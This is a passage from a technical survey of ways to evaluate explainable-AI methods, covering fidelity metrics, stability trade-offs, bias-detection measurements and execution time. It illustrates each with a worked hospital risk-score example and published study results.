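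One could require a minimum distance between explanations, but it is unclear how large that distance should be. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) sets its threshold relative to the distances between explanations when predictions do not conflict. It compares models instead of cases. If two models trained for the same task contradict each other about a case, their explanations should differ. For example, the hospital's retrained model flags the patient who has lowered glucose to 0.4, and its old model does not. An explainer that gives the same reasons for both decisions must be wrong about at least one. This requirement comes closer to what is missing because it makes the explanation depend on the model.

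Conti and colleagues use "separability" for something else, namely how clearly the features within one explanation differ in importance. They run an explainer 50 times on a case, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and measure how much the distributions overlap. From this they find how many of the top features have a reliable order. If the attributions follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ, the distance between two features is

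d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 0.05, glucose and BMI (0.50 and 0.30) are 0.98 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while age and blood pressure (0.15 and 0.05) are 0.81 apart. This measures consistency, and has the same weakness. On two of the four data sets SHAP scored a constant 1 because its attributions barely varied between runs, and so would an explainer that always returned the wrong explanation B.

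### Four ways to measure fidelity

Fidelity is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Measuring it requires running the model, so the fake explanations above cannot pass as easily. Dembinsky and colleagues identified 41 groups of metrics, and 18 of them directly target fidelity, more than any other quality, but researchers have no generally accepted way to measure it.

The oldest use of the word concerns surrogate models. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes fidelity in this sense as the agreement between the surrogate and the original model. For numerical outputs the usual score is R²:

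R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

Here *f* is the black box, *g* is the surrogate, f̄ is the weighted average output, and π(z) is the weight of the altered copy z. A perfect surrogate scores 1. For classifiers, one can instead count how often the two models predict the same class.

Any attribution for the patient with every input at 1 can be used as a surrogate by adding up the attributions of the inputs that are not at the baseline. Over all 16 combinations of inputs, weighted equally, the exact explanation A scores 1. B, which swaps glucose and BMI, scores 0.78, and C, which exaggerates glucose, scores 0.64. The constant explanation scores 0.68, higher than C.

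The weights can favour one explainer. Kernel SHAP fits its formula with the weights

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where k is the number of inputs that keep the patient's values and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With four inputs, a copy that keeps one input counts as much as a copy that keeps three (0.25 each), and a copy that keeps two counts half as much. LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the patient. An R² computed with either explainer's weights therefore measures what that explainer was trying to optimise.

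A removal test checks the ranking of the features instead. The researcher replaces the feature with the highest attribution by its baseline value, then also the next highest, and so on, and runs the model after each step. If the explanation has found the important features, the output should fall quickly. The average output over the n steps is

M = (1/n) Σ f(x₍ₖ₎), for k = 1 to n

where x₍ₖ₎ is the case without its k most important features. Lower is better when the explanation concerns a high output.

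| Order of removal | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's order | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| B's order | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2375 |
| C's order | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Random order, on average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Reverse of A's order | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5625 |

The test detects B's swap and a random explainer. It misses C's error because C ranks the features correctly and the test uses only the ranking, not the sizes of the attributions. The constant explanation doesn't rank the features, so software that breaks ties by column order would remove glucose first, then BMI, age and blood pressure. This would give it A's perfect score, because the table lists the inputs in order of importance. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

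BEExAI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a software package for comparing explainers, lists several variations. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after removing the most important features, by default the top 30%. Sufficiency is the difference that remains between the output and the original after adding only the top features to the baseline, so lower is better. With one feature removed or added, comprehensiveness is 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B, and sufficiency is 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B. With two features, the scores are identical because A and B have the same top two.

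Another variation, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of features and correlates the sum of their attributions with the fall in the model's output. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) uses it to measure faithfulness and uses maximum sensitivity to measure robustness. B has a correlation of 0.65 and C has 0.90. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution would not change an explainer's score.

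Infidelity does take the sizes into account. Yeh and colleagues define it as the average squared error when the explanation predicts how much the output will fall:

INFD = E[(I · e − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a substantial change to the input, e is the explanation, and E is the average over the chosen changes. The dot means multiplying each input's change by its attribution and adding the results. This form suits attributions that work as slopes. For the patient in the example, slopes and contributions are equal because each input is 1 above the baseline.

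If one removes one input at a time, B has errors of 0.20 on glucose and BMI and none on the others, so its infidelity is (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02. C scores 0.033. But if one removes all four inputs together, both score 0, because their attributions sum to the correct total. The choice of changes can therefore matter more than the quality of the explanation:

| Measure | A | B | C | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
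| Surrogate R² (higher is better) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mean output after removal (lower) | 0.1875 | 0.2375 | 0.1875 | 0.375, ties at random |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | undefined |
| Infidelity, one input at a time (lower) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Infidelity, all inputs at once (lower) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. The explanation with the lowest infidelity is the model's gradient if the changes are tiny and affect one input at a time, and the Shapley value if they remove groups of inputs with Kernel SHAP's weights. The choice of changes largely determines which explanation scores best, so a low infidelity score is informative only if the reader cares about those changes.

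Parameter randomisation tests whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned. The researcher explains a case, replaces some or all of the model's learned parameters with random numbers, explains the case again, and compares the two explanations. Here a low similarity is good. Suppose random weights turn the risk score into

risk = 0.10 × glucose + 0.40 × BMI + 0.20 × age + 0.30 × blood pressure

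The exact explanation changes to (0.10, 0.40, 0.20, 0.30), and its Spearman correlation with A is −0.40. The constant explainer and the one that adds a thousandth of each input both return the same numbers as before, so they fail. With four inputs, random weights leave the order unchanged one time in 24, so the test needs several sets of random weights.

Yeh and colleagues applied this test, which Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018, to a network that classifies photographs, randomising only its final layer. With signed values, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations was between 0.10 and 0.18 for all five explainers, so all of them passed. With absolute values, it rose to between 0.57 and 0.62 for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and their smoothed versions, but was only 0.28 for the explainer designed to minimise infidelity. The high correlations are a reason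 for caution about heat maps that discard the sign. They are weaker evidence against the explainers themselves, because some of the similarity may correctly reflect the earlier layers, which had not changed.

Passing this test shows little on its own, because a random explainer passes it, and so does one that always swaps the two largest attributions. The test is useful for ruling out explainers that ignore the model, but finding out whether the remaining explainers are right requires the other three measures.

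### Where removal goes wrong, and the proposed repairs

A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature means replacing its value, which may produce a patient who could not exist. Suppose hospitals record a missing glucose test as 0, and untested patients are mostly emergencies. A model trained on these records might treat a glucose of 0 as a sign of high risk. Replacing a patient's glucose value with 0 would then raise the predicted risk, and an explanation that correctly identifies high glucose as the main cause would do worse on a removal test. Using black as the baseline for images causes a similar problem, because turning a dark pixel black changes almost nothing, even if the model relies on that pixel being dark.

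One repair is to draw the replacement values from real data, either from any patient or only from patients who resemble this one in the remaining inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a dispute over the same choice in calculating Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer to replace features independently, arguing that the alternative treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that independent replacement runs the model on inputs unlike any in the data, which can give strongly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

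If glucose and BMI are equal in every patient on record, replacing glucose alone by 0 lowers the risk score by 0.50, but replacing it with a value compatible with the patient's BMI leaves glucose at 1 and the score unchanged. The first result describes the formula, while the second describes what one could predict without the glucose test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that papers state which definition they use. A removal score should also use the same replacement as the explainer, or a correct explanation will look unfaithful.

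Redundant features can make the ranking of explanations by infidelity depend on which removals are tested, even when every input is realistic. Suppose a model takes the higher of two glucose readings, one from the laboratory and one from home, and multiplies it by 0.50. When both readings are 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 0.50. The Shapley values are 0.25 each. If the test removes one reading at a time, the Shapley explanation has an average infidelity of 0.0625, while an explanation that assigns 0 to both readings has a perfect infidelity of 0. If the test also includes removing both readings together, the ranking reverses, with an average infidelity of 0.042 for the Shapley explanation and 0.083 for the other.

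Testing features in groups is therefore a sensible fix. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* describes Sensitivity-n, which correlates the summed attributions with the change in output over groups of n features. Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares from images, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel reveal most of what it showed. But the number of possible groups grows so quickly that one can test only a small sample.

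A more drastic fix is to remove the supposedly important features from all the data and train a new model without them. If accuracy falls sharply, the features mattered. The new model is not tested on unfamiliar inputs, because its training data lacked the same features. But it is not the model that the explanation described. If glucose and BMI are always equal, a model trained without glucose can give BMI a weight of 0.80 and reproduce every risk score. The test would show glucose to be unimportant, although half of the patient's original score came from it. Retraining is suited to finding which features carry information in the data, but it is a poor test of whether a particular hospital's model used glucose. It also requires training a new model for each explainer and each number of removed features.

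None of these repairs removes the advantage of an explainer that works in the same way as the test. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, which scores features by removing them. It warns that a correlation can rise significantly when an explainer and a metric rely on similar changes to the input. It describes another measure, selectivity, as fairer for comparing Feature Ablation with the other two, though less able to tell explainers apart. Researchers should report at least one score based on input changes that none of the explainers was designed around. A further problem is whether the many fidelity scores agree with one another.

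### Does stability cost fidelity?

Stability and fidelity can conflict, but they can also improve together. The constant explainer is as stable as possible and has poor fidelity, but very unstable explanations have poor fidelity too. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation reacts to small input changes much more strongly than the model does, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Removing that excess instability can improve both scores.

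Their experiments support this. They made 12 comparisons between smoothed and unsmoothed versions of three gradient explainers, using three collections of images. Of the 24 sensitivity and infidelity scores, 22 improved and two did not change. Some of the gains in fidelity were tiny, however. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing lowered the sensitivity of plain gradients from 1.16 to 0.59, but their infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. The smoothing was also modest, and the accompanying proof holds only if the model itself varies little around the case.

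The method used to make LIME more stable affects its fidelity. According to *ALIME* (2019), fitting the surrogate to training data instead of random points improves stability but lowers local fidelity. The paper's method keeps the random points and changes their weights using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs. The paper reports that this improves both stability and local fidelity on three healthcare data sets.

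Combining explanations can also help with both. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* looks for the best weighted average of several explainers' attributions. The simple average of B and C is (0.55, 0.31, 0.105, 0.035), and its infidelity, measured by removing one input at a time, is 0.0012, about a sixteenth of B's. The errors of B and C happen to cancel here, which won't always be the case. But the infidelity of an average is never higher than the average infidelity of its parts, and the same is true of maximum sensitivity.

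Even without avoidable noise, fidelity and stability conflict for most models. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) defines the most faithful explanation as the model's gradient and the most robust as one that does not vary between similar inputs. Suppose a nonlinear model has a slope of 0.40 for glucose in one patient and 0.60 in a very similar patient. Reporting those slopes is perfectly faithful, but perfect stability requires reporting the same value for both, such as 0.50. An explainer that gives equal weight to the squared errors and the squared difference between the two explanations would report 0.467 and 0.533. Only a model whose slopes never change, such as the risk score, avoids this conflict.

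Tadesse and colleagues add two more properties, smoothness across similar features and low complexity, and write that no explanation can maximise all four unless the model is linear. This seems impossible even for a linear model, because they measure complexity by the sum of the absolute attributions, which is lowest when every attribution is 0. Their method lets users set the weight of each property directly. This is more predictable than adjusting an existing explainer, since they found that changing SmoothGrad's settings can affect faithfulness and robustness in unintuitive ways. In *Explainability, Quantified*, Perotti, Borile and colleagues (2024) benchmarked explainers on tabular data and found both correlations and trade-offs between desirable properties, so they also leave the balance to the user.

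## Bias detection: three measurements under one name

A faithful explanation of an unfair model should reveal the unfairness. If a hospital's model raises a patient's score because he is a man, the attribution for sex should be large, and a doctor who reads the explanation should notice. Bias detection is meant to capture this, but researchers use that name, or the related "fairness of explanations", for three different measurements. A detection experiment tests whether people who see explanations notice a bias in the model. An attribution gap is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the average attribution of a feature. A quality gap is the difference between two groups in how good their explanations are, for example in fidelity or stability. These measurements can disagree, since the quality gap can be large for a perfectly fair model and zero for a very unfair one.

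### Detection experiments

ElShawi and colleagues tested explainers of healthcare models in this way, and SHAP and MAPLE performed best. The value of such a ranking depends on what the researcher compares the detection rate with.

Some participants will call any model biased. Suppose 80% of the people who see explainer X's output say that a biased model is biased, but 70% say the same about a fair one. With explainer Y, the figures are 60% and 20%. X has the higher detection rate, but the gap between the biased and fair models is 40 percentage points with Y and only 10 with X. People may also notice the bias from the model's decisions alone, so a good experiment needs a group that sees the decisions without explanations.

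*Two4Two* (2021) reports that many studies with human participants have no such baseline. It offers a generator of artificial images with planted biases that strongly affect a model's predictions but are hard to notice in the training images. A trial with 30 people used a grid of example images as the baseline. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) cites two studies in which explanations seemed to help people find biases and four in which they helped less than claimed. It also notes that Twitter users discovered, presumably from the cropped pictures alone, that the company's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour.

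In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained one face-recognition model, the fair one, on a balanced set of synthetic faces. They trained two others on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty participants each made 32 comparisons between heat maps of these models. The heat maps came from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, an explainer that passes a network's output back through its layers to the pixels.

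When the biased model's training images showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to guessing (p = 0.36). When the training images showed light-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not reliably track the models' fairness either. The p-values correspond to about 300 choices for each pair of models, several from each participant. A simple binomial test treats those choices as independent, so p = 0.005 probably overstates the evidence that heat maps actively mislead people, though nothing in the results suggests that the heat maps helped.

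This kind of bias may be especially hard to see in a heat map. The fault came from the choice of training faces, while a heat map shows which parts of one picture influenced the model's output. Two models could both rely on the eyes and nose, yet one could be much worse at recognising dark-skinned people. An attribution for tabular data at least includes the feature's name, so a reader who sees "sex: +0.20" knows that sex may be a source of bias.

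*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested tables of data with 818 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning. The model recommended whether to give someone a loan, based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was trained on US census data in which 31% of men but only 11% of women qualified for a loan. Each participant saw three male applicants, three female applicants, and one pair who were identical except for sex but received different recommendations. Participants then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model was fair and whether it included potentially discriminating factors. The perceived-bias score counts the answers that suggest bias.

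Six groups saw the same applicants through six different displays. Five came from familiar explainers or from ELI5, a package that lists contributions in a coloured table. The sixth, the ceteris-paribus profile, has a graph for each feature showing how the output would change if only that feature changed.

| Display | Perceived bias | Comprehension | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP force plot (one bar) | 15.0 | 38.7 | 45.8 |
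| LIME | 14.2 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| ELI5 | 13.9 | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| SHAP waterfall plot (stacked bars) | 12.6 | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 10.5 | 23.9 | 58.3 |

These results compare chart designs rather than explainers, because Kaufman and colleagues deliberately gave all the displays the same feature order and contribution values, with SHAP's order as the default. The row for LIME therefore shows how people respond to LIME's bar chart, whatever LIME itself would have calculated. The two SHAP plots always carry the same information, yet they are 2.4 points apart, three times the difference between the force plot and LIME. If an experiment finds SHAP better than LIME at exposing bias, the choice of chart may be the reason.

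The ranking for trust is the exact reverse of the ranking for perceived bias. This is appropriate when the model is biased, but it makes ElShawi and colleagues' list harder to interpret, because the list includes both bias detection and trust. If their trust questions concerned models with faults, Anchors' first place on trust could be a weakness.

Kaufman and colleagues followed the comparison with three experiments, each changing one thing. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

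| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fair one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Adding extra graphs to a simple display of the biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The biased model in the second row recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set, while the fair model recommended them for both at nearly equal rates. Even so, the effect on perceived bias was small (d = 0.33). If the scores were normally distributed, a random participant who saw the biased model would perceive more bias than a random participant who saw the fair one only about 59% of the time. Adding graphs to the display lowered perceived bias almost as much as making the model fair did, although the graphs did not change the model's behaviour.

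Participants' own prospects mattered more than either. Those who expected a loan from the model, or agreed that it should refuse them, perceived far less bias (d = −0.98). Some participants called even the fair model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age, and all 19 non-binary participants found both models discriminatory. Kaufman and colleagues note that bias against women is so well known that the word "sex" may have made people suspicious. People might miss a bias involving a feature less associated with discrimination, such as postcode.

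Noticing a bias is also different from acting on it. According to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*, clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate with a biased model, even though explanations showed that it was using irrelevant information. Survey participants who are asked about discrimination know what to look for, whereas a busy doctor has to work that out alone.

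### Attribution gaps

An attribution gap requires no participants. The researcher explains many cases, averages one feature's attribution within each group, and subtracts:

Gⱼ = (1/n₁) Σ eᵢⱼ − (1/n₀) Σ eᵢⱼ

Here eᵢⱼ is the attribution of feature j in case i. The first sum runs over the n₁ men and the second over the n₀ women. For a protected attribute, which law or ethics forbids as a ground for decisions, a large gap suggests that the model treats the groups differently because of it.

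The method has a well-known blind spot, which a variant of the risk score can illustrate. Suppose flagged patients get a place in a prevention programme, so a flag is an advantage. The hospital trains its model on old scores by doctors who used the original formula but added 0.20 for men. The records contain equally many men and women, with the same range of glucose, BMI and age. Blood pressure is at 1 for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, and at 0 for everyone else. The model learns the doctors' habit:

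score = 0.50 × glucose + 0.30 × BMI + 0.15 × age + 0.05 × blood pressure + 0.20 × male

With a baseline of 0, the attribution of sex is 0.20 for every man and 0 for every woman, so the gap is 0.20. The hospital then deletes sex from the data and retrains the model. Blood pressure partly reveals a patient's sex, so the linear formula that best fits the old scores now gives it more weight:

score = 0.04 + 0.50 × glucose + 0.30 × BMI + 0.15 × age + 0.17 × blood pressure

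Suppose a group of patients all have glucose at 0.6, BMI at 0.5 and age at 1, with the same pattern of blood pressure as in the records. The hospital still flags scores of 0.75 or more.

| | Model with sex | Model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution gap for sex | 0.20 | none |
| Attribution gap for blood pressure | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Gap in average score | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Men flagged | 100% | 80% |
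| Women flagged | 0% | 20% |

The gap for sex has disappeared, but men are still four times as likely as women to get a place. Someone who checked only the protected attribute would wrongly conclude that the hospital had solved the problem.

Such stand-ins are common. In the census data that many fairness studies use, one feature records whether someone is a husband or a wife. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined four data sets, on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. In all four, the other features predicted a person's sex or race better than chance.

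One remedy is to calculate the gap for every feature. With SHAP and a common baseline, each case's attributions sum to its score minus the baseline score, so the gaps for all features sum to the gap in average scores. In the table, blood pressure accounts for the whole remaining difference of 0.10. But this does not show that the difference is unfair. If high blood pressure makes the programme more useful, even a fair model would favour the group that has more of it. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide how much weight blood pressure deserves.

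Another option is to keep sex as a column that the model ignores and calculate SHAP values with the realistic replacements that Aas, Jullum and Løland defend. Knowing that a patient is a man then raises his expected blood pressure, which raises his expected score to 0.051 above the average. Sex gets half of this increase as its Shapley value, because it adds nothing once blood pressure is known. For women, the value is equally large but negative, so the gap between men's and women's SHAP values for sex is 0.051. With independent replacements, the gap is 0. Two careful auditors using SHAP on the same model could therefore disagree about whether sex plays any role.

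Averaging the absolute values of attributions, as people often do when they rank features by importance, can also hide a gap. Suppose the baseline is an average patient, halfway between male and female. In the model with sex, the attribution of sex is then +0.10 for men and −0.10 for women. The gap is still 0.20, but the average absolute value is 0.10 for both groups.

The choice of cases matters for a similar reason. Definitions of fairness differ in whom they compare. Demographic parity requires the model to favour equal shares of both groups, while equal opportunity requires this only among people who deserve the favourable outcome. A researcher may therefore want to average attributions over all the patients the model flagged, or only those it flagged correctly. In the example, the model that includes sex flags no women, so there would be no women's explanations to average, and the most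 extreme discrimination would produce no score.

Counterfactual explainers such as DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations) need a different calculation. One can count how often the suggested change includes the protected attribute, or measure how far members of each group would have to move to get a different decision. In the example, the model that uses sex refuses every woman but would accept each of them if her sex were changed to male, which exposes the bias. In the model that doesn't use sex, every refused patient scores 0.64 and could reach the threshold by raising glucose from 0.6 to 0.82. Men and women have to move the same distance, so the gap is zero, even though the model refuses four times as many women as men.

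Researchers can find unequal outcomes without an explainer by counting the flags in each group. Attribution gaps can also suggest a cause, but their reliability depends on the explainer's fidelity to the model.

### Gaps in explanation quality

Explanations can also be worse for one group than for another, even if the model itself is fair. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, describe a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name. If the explanations for men show this, doctors will distrust the model and use their own judgement. If the explanations for women point to fever and heart rate instead, doctors will trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

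Their procedure scores the explanation of every case, averages the scores within each group, and tests whether the averages differ. It works with almost any indicator. For fidelity, they add random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and measure how much the model's predicted probability changes. A large change shows that the explanation missed something important. For stability, they average the distances between the original explanation and those of five slightly altered copies of the case. For consistency, they do the same with explanations from five new runs.

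Suppose that, for the original risk score, men get the exact explanation A and women get B, which swaps glucose and BMI. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every input except the top feature changes the score by an average of 0.027 for men and 0.042 for women, because only the women's glucose values receive noise. If the top two features are both kept free of noise, the average change is 0.013 for both groups and the quality gap disappears.

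Dai and colleagues applied five such measures to six explainers, using data on credit, students and criminal defendants. They explained a linear model and a neural network, and repeated everything on five random splits of each data set. Of the 162 combinations, 18.5% had a statistically significant gap. The last column below shows how many to expect by chance. Ten averages can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only eight are lopsided enough to count as significant, so the false-alarm rate is about 3%.

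| Measure | Significant gaps | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to a linear model's known weights | 2 of 18 | 0.6 |
| Fidelity by adding noise | 11 of 36 | 1.1 |
| Number of important features | 11 of 36 | 1.1 |
| Stability | 5 of 36 | 1.1 |
| Consistency | 1 of 36 | 1.1 |

The fidelity gaps look real as a group. Seven of the 11 found by adding noise concerned the neural network. The single consistency gap is what chance would produce. No individual result is strong, because the smallest p-value this test can normally give is 0.008, which is too large to remain significant after correcting for 162 tests. The five splits also overlap and come from the same data, so a gap that appears in all of them may still be a peculiarity of that data set. Integrated Gradients had significant gaps in 9 of its 27 combinations, SHAP in 8 and MAPLE in 1.

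Dai and colleagues accept that a gap between groups in the number of important features may be correct, since a model may use more information about one group. A gap in stability may also be correct. If a model's output jumps at a certain age and more women than men are near that age, correct explanations will be less stable for women. Fidelity is different, because nobody has a good reason to want less accurate explanations for one group.

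Balagopalan and colleagues, working at the same time, studied only fidelity, but in more detail. They take fidelity in the surrogate sense, the match between the simple model and the black box, and measure the gap in two ways:

gap from average = largest value of (F − F₉)

gap between groups = average of |F₉ − Fₕ| over all pairs of groups

F is the fidelity over all cases, and F_g and F_h are the fidelities for groups g and h. Suppose the explainer matches the black box for 95% of 900 men and 75% of 100 women. The average fidelity is 93%, but the gap from average is 18 points and the gap between groups is 20. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap from average would fall to 10 points, although women's explanations would be no better.

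The gap between groups for LIME, measured by accuracy, was usually larger when the black box was a neural network:

| Data set and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 2.4% | 20.6% |
| Law students, by race | 1.5% | 12.2% |
| Intensive care, by sex | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.3% | 2.4% |

LIME's linear formula suits logistic regression, but it may fit a neural network better for some groups than for others. On the income data, the gap from average was 6.9%, only a third of the gap between groups. With two groups, that ratio is possible only if the worse-explained group makes up two thirds of the data. The income data contain about twice as many men as women, so the men must have had the worse explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues also note that the worst-explained group is not always the minority.

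SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but this doesn't show that its explanations were correct. Its attributions always add up to the right total, but so do those in the wrong explanations B and C, which would also have no gap. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features, as people often do to keep explanations short, SHAP had gaps too.

They also prove a connection between quality gaps and the model's own fairness. Write the simple model's output for each case as the black box's output plus an error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

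gap in E's outputs − gap in B's outputs = average error in group 1 − average error in group 0

where B is the black box and E is the simple model. If the hospital's model flags 40% of men and 20% of women, but the surrogate flags 30% of each, the surrogate looks perfectly fair. Its average error is −10 points for men and +10 for women, and the difference of −20 cancels the model's bias exactly. Someone who judged the hospital's model by its surrogate would miss the bias.

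The converse does not hold, because errors can cancel within a group. If a surrogate's score is 0.10 too high for half of the women and 0.10 too low for the other half, the average error is zero. The surrogate then gives the correct average difference between men and women, even though every woman's explanation is wrong. The average absolute error is therefore worth reporting alongside the average error.

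Balagopalan and colleagues tried several repairs. One was to fit LIME's linear formula twice, giving extra weight the second time to the points it had got wrong. With neural networks, this reduced the gap on three of the four data sets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of 1 to 2% often remained. They also balanced the groups in the training data for a decision tree that imitates the whole black box. This mostly made little difference and once made the gap considerably larger. Making the black box fairer usually helped. On the law-school data, the tree's gap fell from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the black box also became less accurate.

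The most promising result came from limiting the intensive-care models to ten features that revealed little about a patient's sex, which reduced the accuracy gaps to between 0 and 0.6%. This suggests that the stand-ins behind hidden attribution gaps also contribute to quality gaps. However, the restriction removed most of the models' 49 features, and a gap of up to 6.6% remained on a measure based on ranking patients rather than classifying them.

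Whether such gaps harm anyone depends on how people use the explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated law-school admissions and found worse decisions for disadvantaged groups when the explanations were less fair. But a simulation has to assume how admissions officers respond to an explanation, and the detection experiments suggest that people's responses depend heavily on how the explanation is displayed.

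### Does bias detection measure the explanation?

A quality gap concerns the explanations, since it compares their scores. The objection to the other two measurements is that they score something other than the explanations. An attribution gap of 0.20 for sex describes the hospital's model, and a perfect explainer would report a gap of 0 for a model that ignored sex. Treating a larger gap as better "bias detection" would reward explainers for exaggerating. The results of detection experiments also depend on the participants, as the differences among Kaufman and colleagues' participants show.

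Finding faults is one of the main reasons for explaining a model. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) observe that work on XAI often names bias detection as a motive but often doesn't specify how an explainer would help. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023) cites a review of over 100 publications on what explanations should achieve, including fairness, in which only some articles supported their claims with empirical evidence. The claim that explanations expose bias therefore needs to be tested.

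The reply works well for detection experiments. When a researcher randomly assigns people to different explanations of the same model, differences between viewers average out, leaving the effect of the explanations. That effect includes the chart as well as the numbers, which is reasonable because a doctor sees both. The result still covers only one kind of bias and one kind of viewer, so it supports a claim such as "this display helps laypeople notice that a loan model uses sex" better than it supports a general ranking of explainers.

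It works less well for attribution gaps, which are used to audit models, not to score explainers. They also cannot show that a suspicious model is unbiased, since people can deliberately make explanations conceal a bias. A researcher can use an attribution gap to test an explainer's fidelity on a single feature, but only if the model's bias is known in advance, for example because the researcher planted a bonus of 0.20 for men. An explainer that reported a gap of 0.10 would then have missed half of the bias, and one that reported 0.40 would have doubled it.

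## Execution time: what an explanation costs to compute

Execution time is how long an explainer takes to produce an explanation on stated hardware. Dembinsky and colleagues identified 41 groups of metrics, and only this one concerns efficiency. Most of the 34 publications in the group measure time in seconds for a fixed input, model and data set. Some instead analyse how the number of steps grows, and one also examines how well the work divides among several processors.

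Researchers can directly compare the time in seconds needed to compute a rule from Anchors and an attribution from LIME, but the result depends on when they start and stop timing.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Some explainers do most of their work before the first patient arrives. FastSHAP, for example, trains a neural network to output approximate Shapley values, and each explanation then takes one quick pass through that network. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, timed set-up and explanation separately. They used ten data sets, two NVIDIA A100 graphics processors (GPUs) and three repetitions, and every explainer explained the same model:

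| Explainer | Set-up (s) | Each explanation (s) | Total for 1 (s) | Total for 50 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.003 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 730 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.0 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 2,685 |
| FastSHAP | 58.4 | 0.027 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 105.0 | 0.027 | 105.0 | 106.3 |

LIME is the fastest of the four for a single explanation, but FastSHAP takes less total time from the fifth explanation onward. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a more extreme case on credit data. Its explainer produced 7,896 explanations in 0.78 seconds, while SHAP took 522 seconds, making it 666 times faster than SHAP. But its explainer needed 0.66 seconds to start up, and SHAP needed only about 0.07 seconds per explanation. For a single customer, SHAP would have been roughly ten times faster.

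The average time per explanation in a batch can be much shorter than the time a user waits. If a GPU explains 1,000 patients together in 10 seconds, the average is 0.01 seconds per patient, but a doctor may still wait 10 seconds for the first result. The first run can also be slow because the software is loading or compiling code. SHAP's *Benchmark XGBoost explanations* therefore runs every explainer once before the timed comparison.

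### What a timing report must state

Hardware can affect execution time more than the choice of explainer does. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), running SHAP for tree models on a GPU instead of a CPU cut the time from 5,428 to 160 seconds on one data set (a 34-fold speed-up) and from 177 to 11 seconds on another (16-fold). Because the speed-up differed between data sets, no single factor converts timings between the two machines.

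Execution time also depends on the model, because most explainers run it many times. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) applied Kernel SHAP to three models of the same banknote data, and the times ranged from 1,540 to 10,079 seconds. These times were unusually long partly because the researchers used every training sample as background data, the reference cases that supply values for missing inputs. SHAP's running time grows in proportion to the number of these cases, as *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* confirmed for tree models.

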